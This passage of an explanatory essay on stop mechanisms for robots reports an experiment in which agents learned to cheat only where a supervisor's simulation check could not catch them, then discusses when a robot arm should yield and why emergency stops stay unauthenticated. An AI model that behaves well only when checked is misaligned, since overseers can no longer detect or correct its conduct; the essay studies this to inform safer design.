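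If the stop operates during training, the robot can learn to get around it. In another of Langlois and Everitt's experiments, an agent could do a task in simulation or in reality, and could cheat in either for an extra point. Whenever it chose reality, a supervisor first checked its policy in simulation and stopped the agent if it would cheat there. In all 100 training runs, agents trained with evolution strategies, which keep whichever versions of a policy score highest overall, learned to cheat only in reality. Agents trained with Q-learning cheated in both and kept being stopped, so they scored lower, but their cheating was visible in simulation.

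A stop triggered by a button is harder to fool than one triggered by a judgement about the robot's intentions. Engineers should still measure resistance without using the stop unless it is needed, because making the robot sit down could hide that it was about to kick.

### Yielding to the right hands

The easiest way to pass a service test is to train a robot never to resist anything, but this could add repair costs. Suppose a hypothetical warehouse arm receives 100 firm contacts a year, 20 from technicians and 80 from carts that could damage it. Yielding to a cart costs $50 in repairs on average, and pulling away from a technician costs $200 in lost time.

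| Behaviour | Repairs | Lost time | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always yields | $4,000 | $0 | $4,000 |
| Always pulls away | $0 | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| Responds correctly 90% of the time | $400 | $400 | $800 |

With these figures, an arm that never resists does no better than one that always resists, and an arm that discriminates even imperfectly does far better than either. If pulling away can injure someone, the arm should yield more readily, and padding or a guard rail can help protect it from carts.

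Theft complicates this, because a robot that goes limp for anyone is easy to carry off. Authentication can restrict who opens the robot, changes its software or puts it into service mode. It shouldn't restrict the emergency stop, since a person whose hand is caught in a joint has no time to prove who they are. A thief can use the emergency stop too, but locks, alarms and tracking are a better defense than training the robot to resist, because it may be unable to tell a thief from a bystander who is dragging it off somebody's foot.
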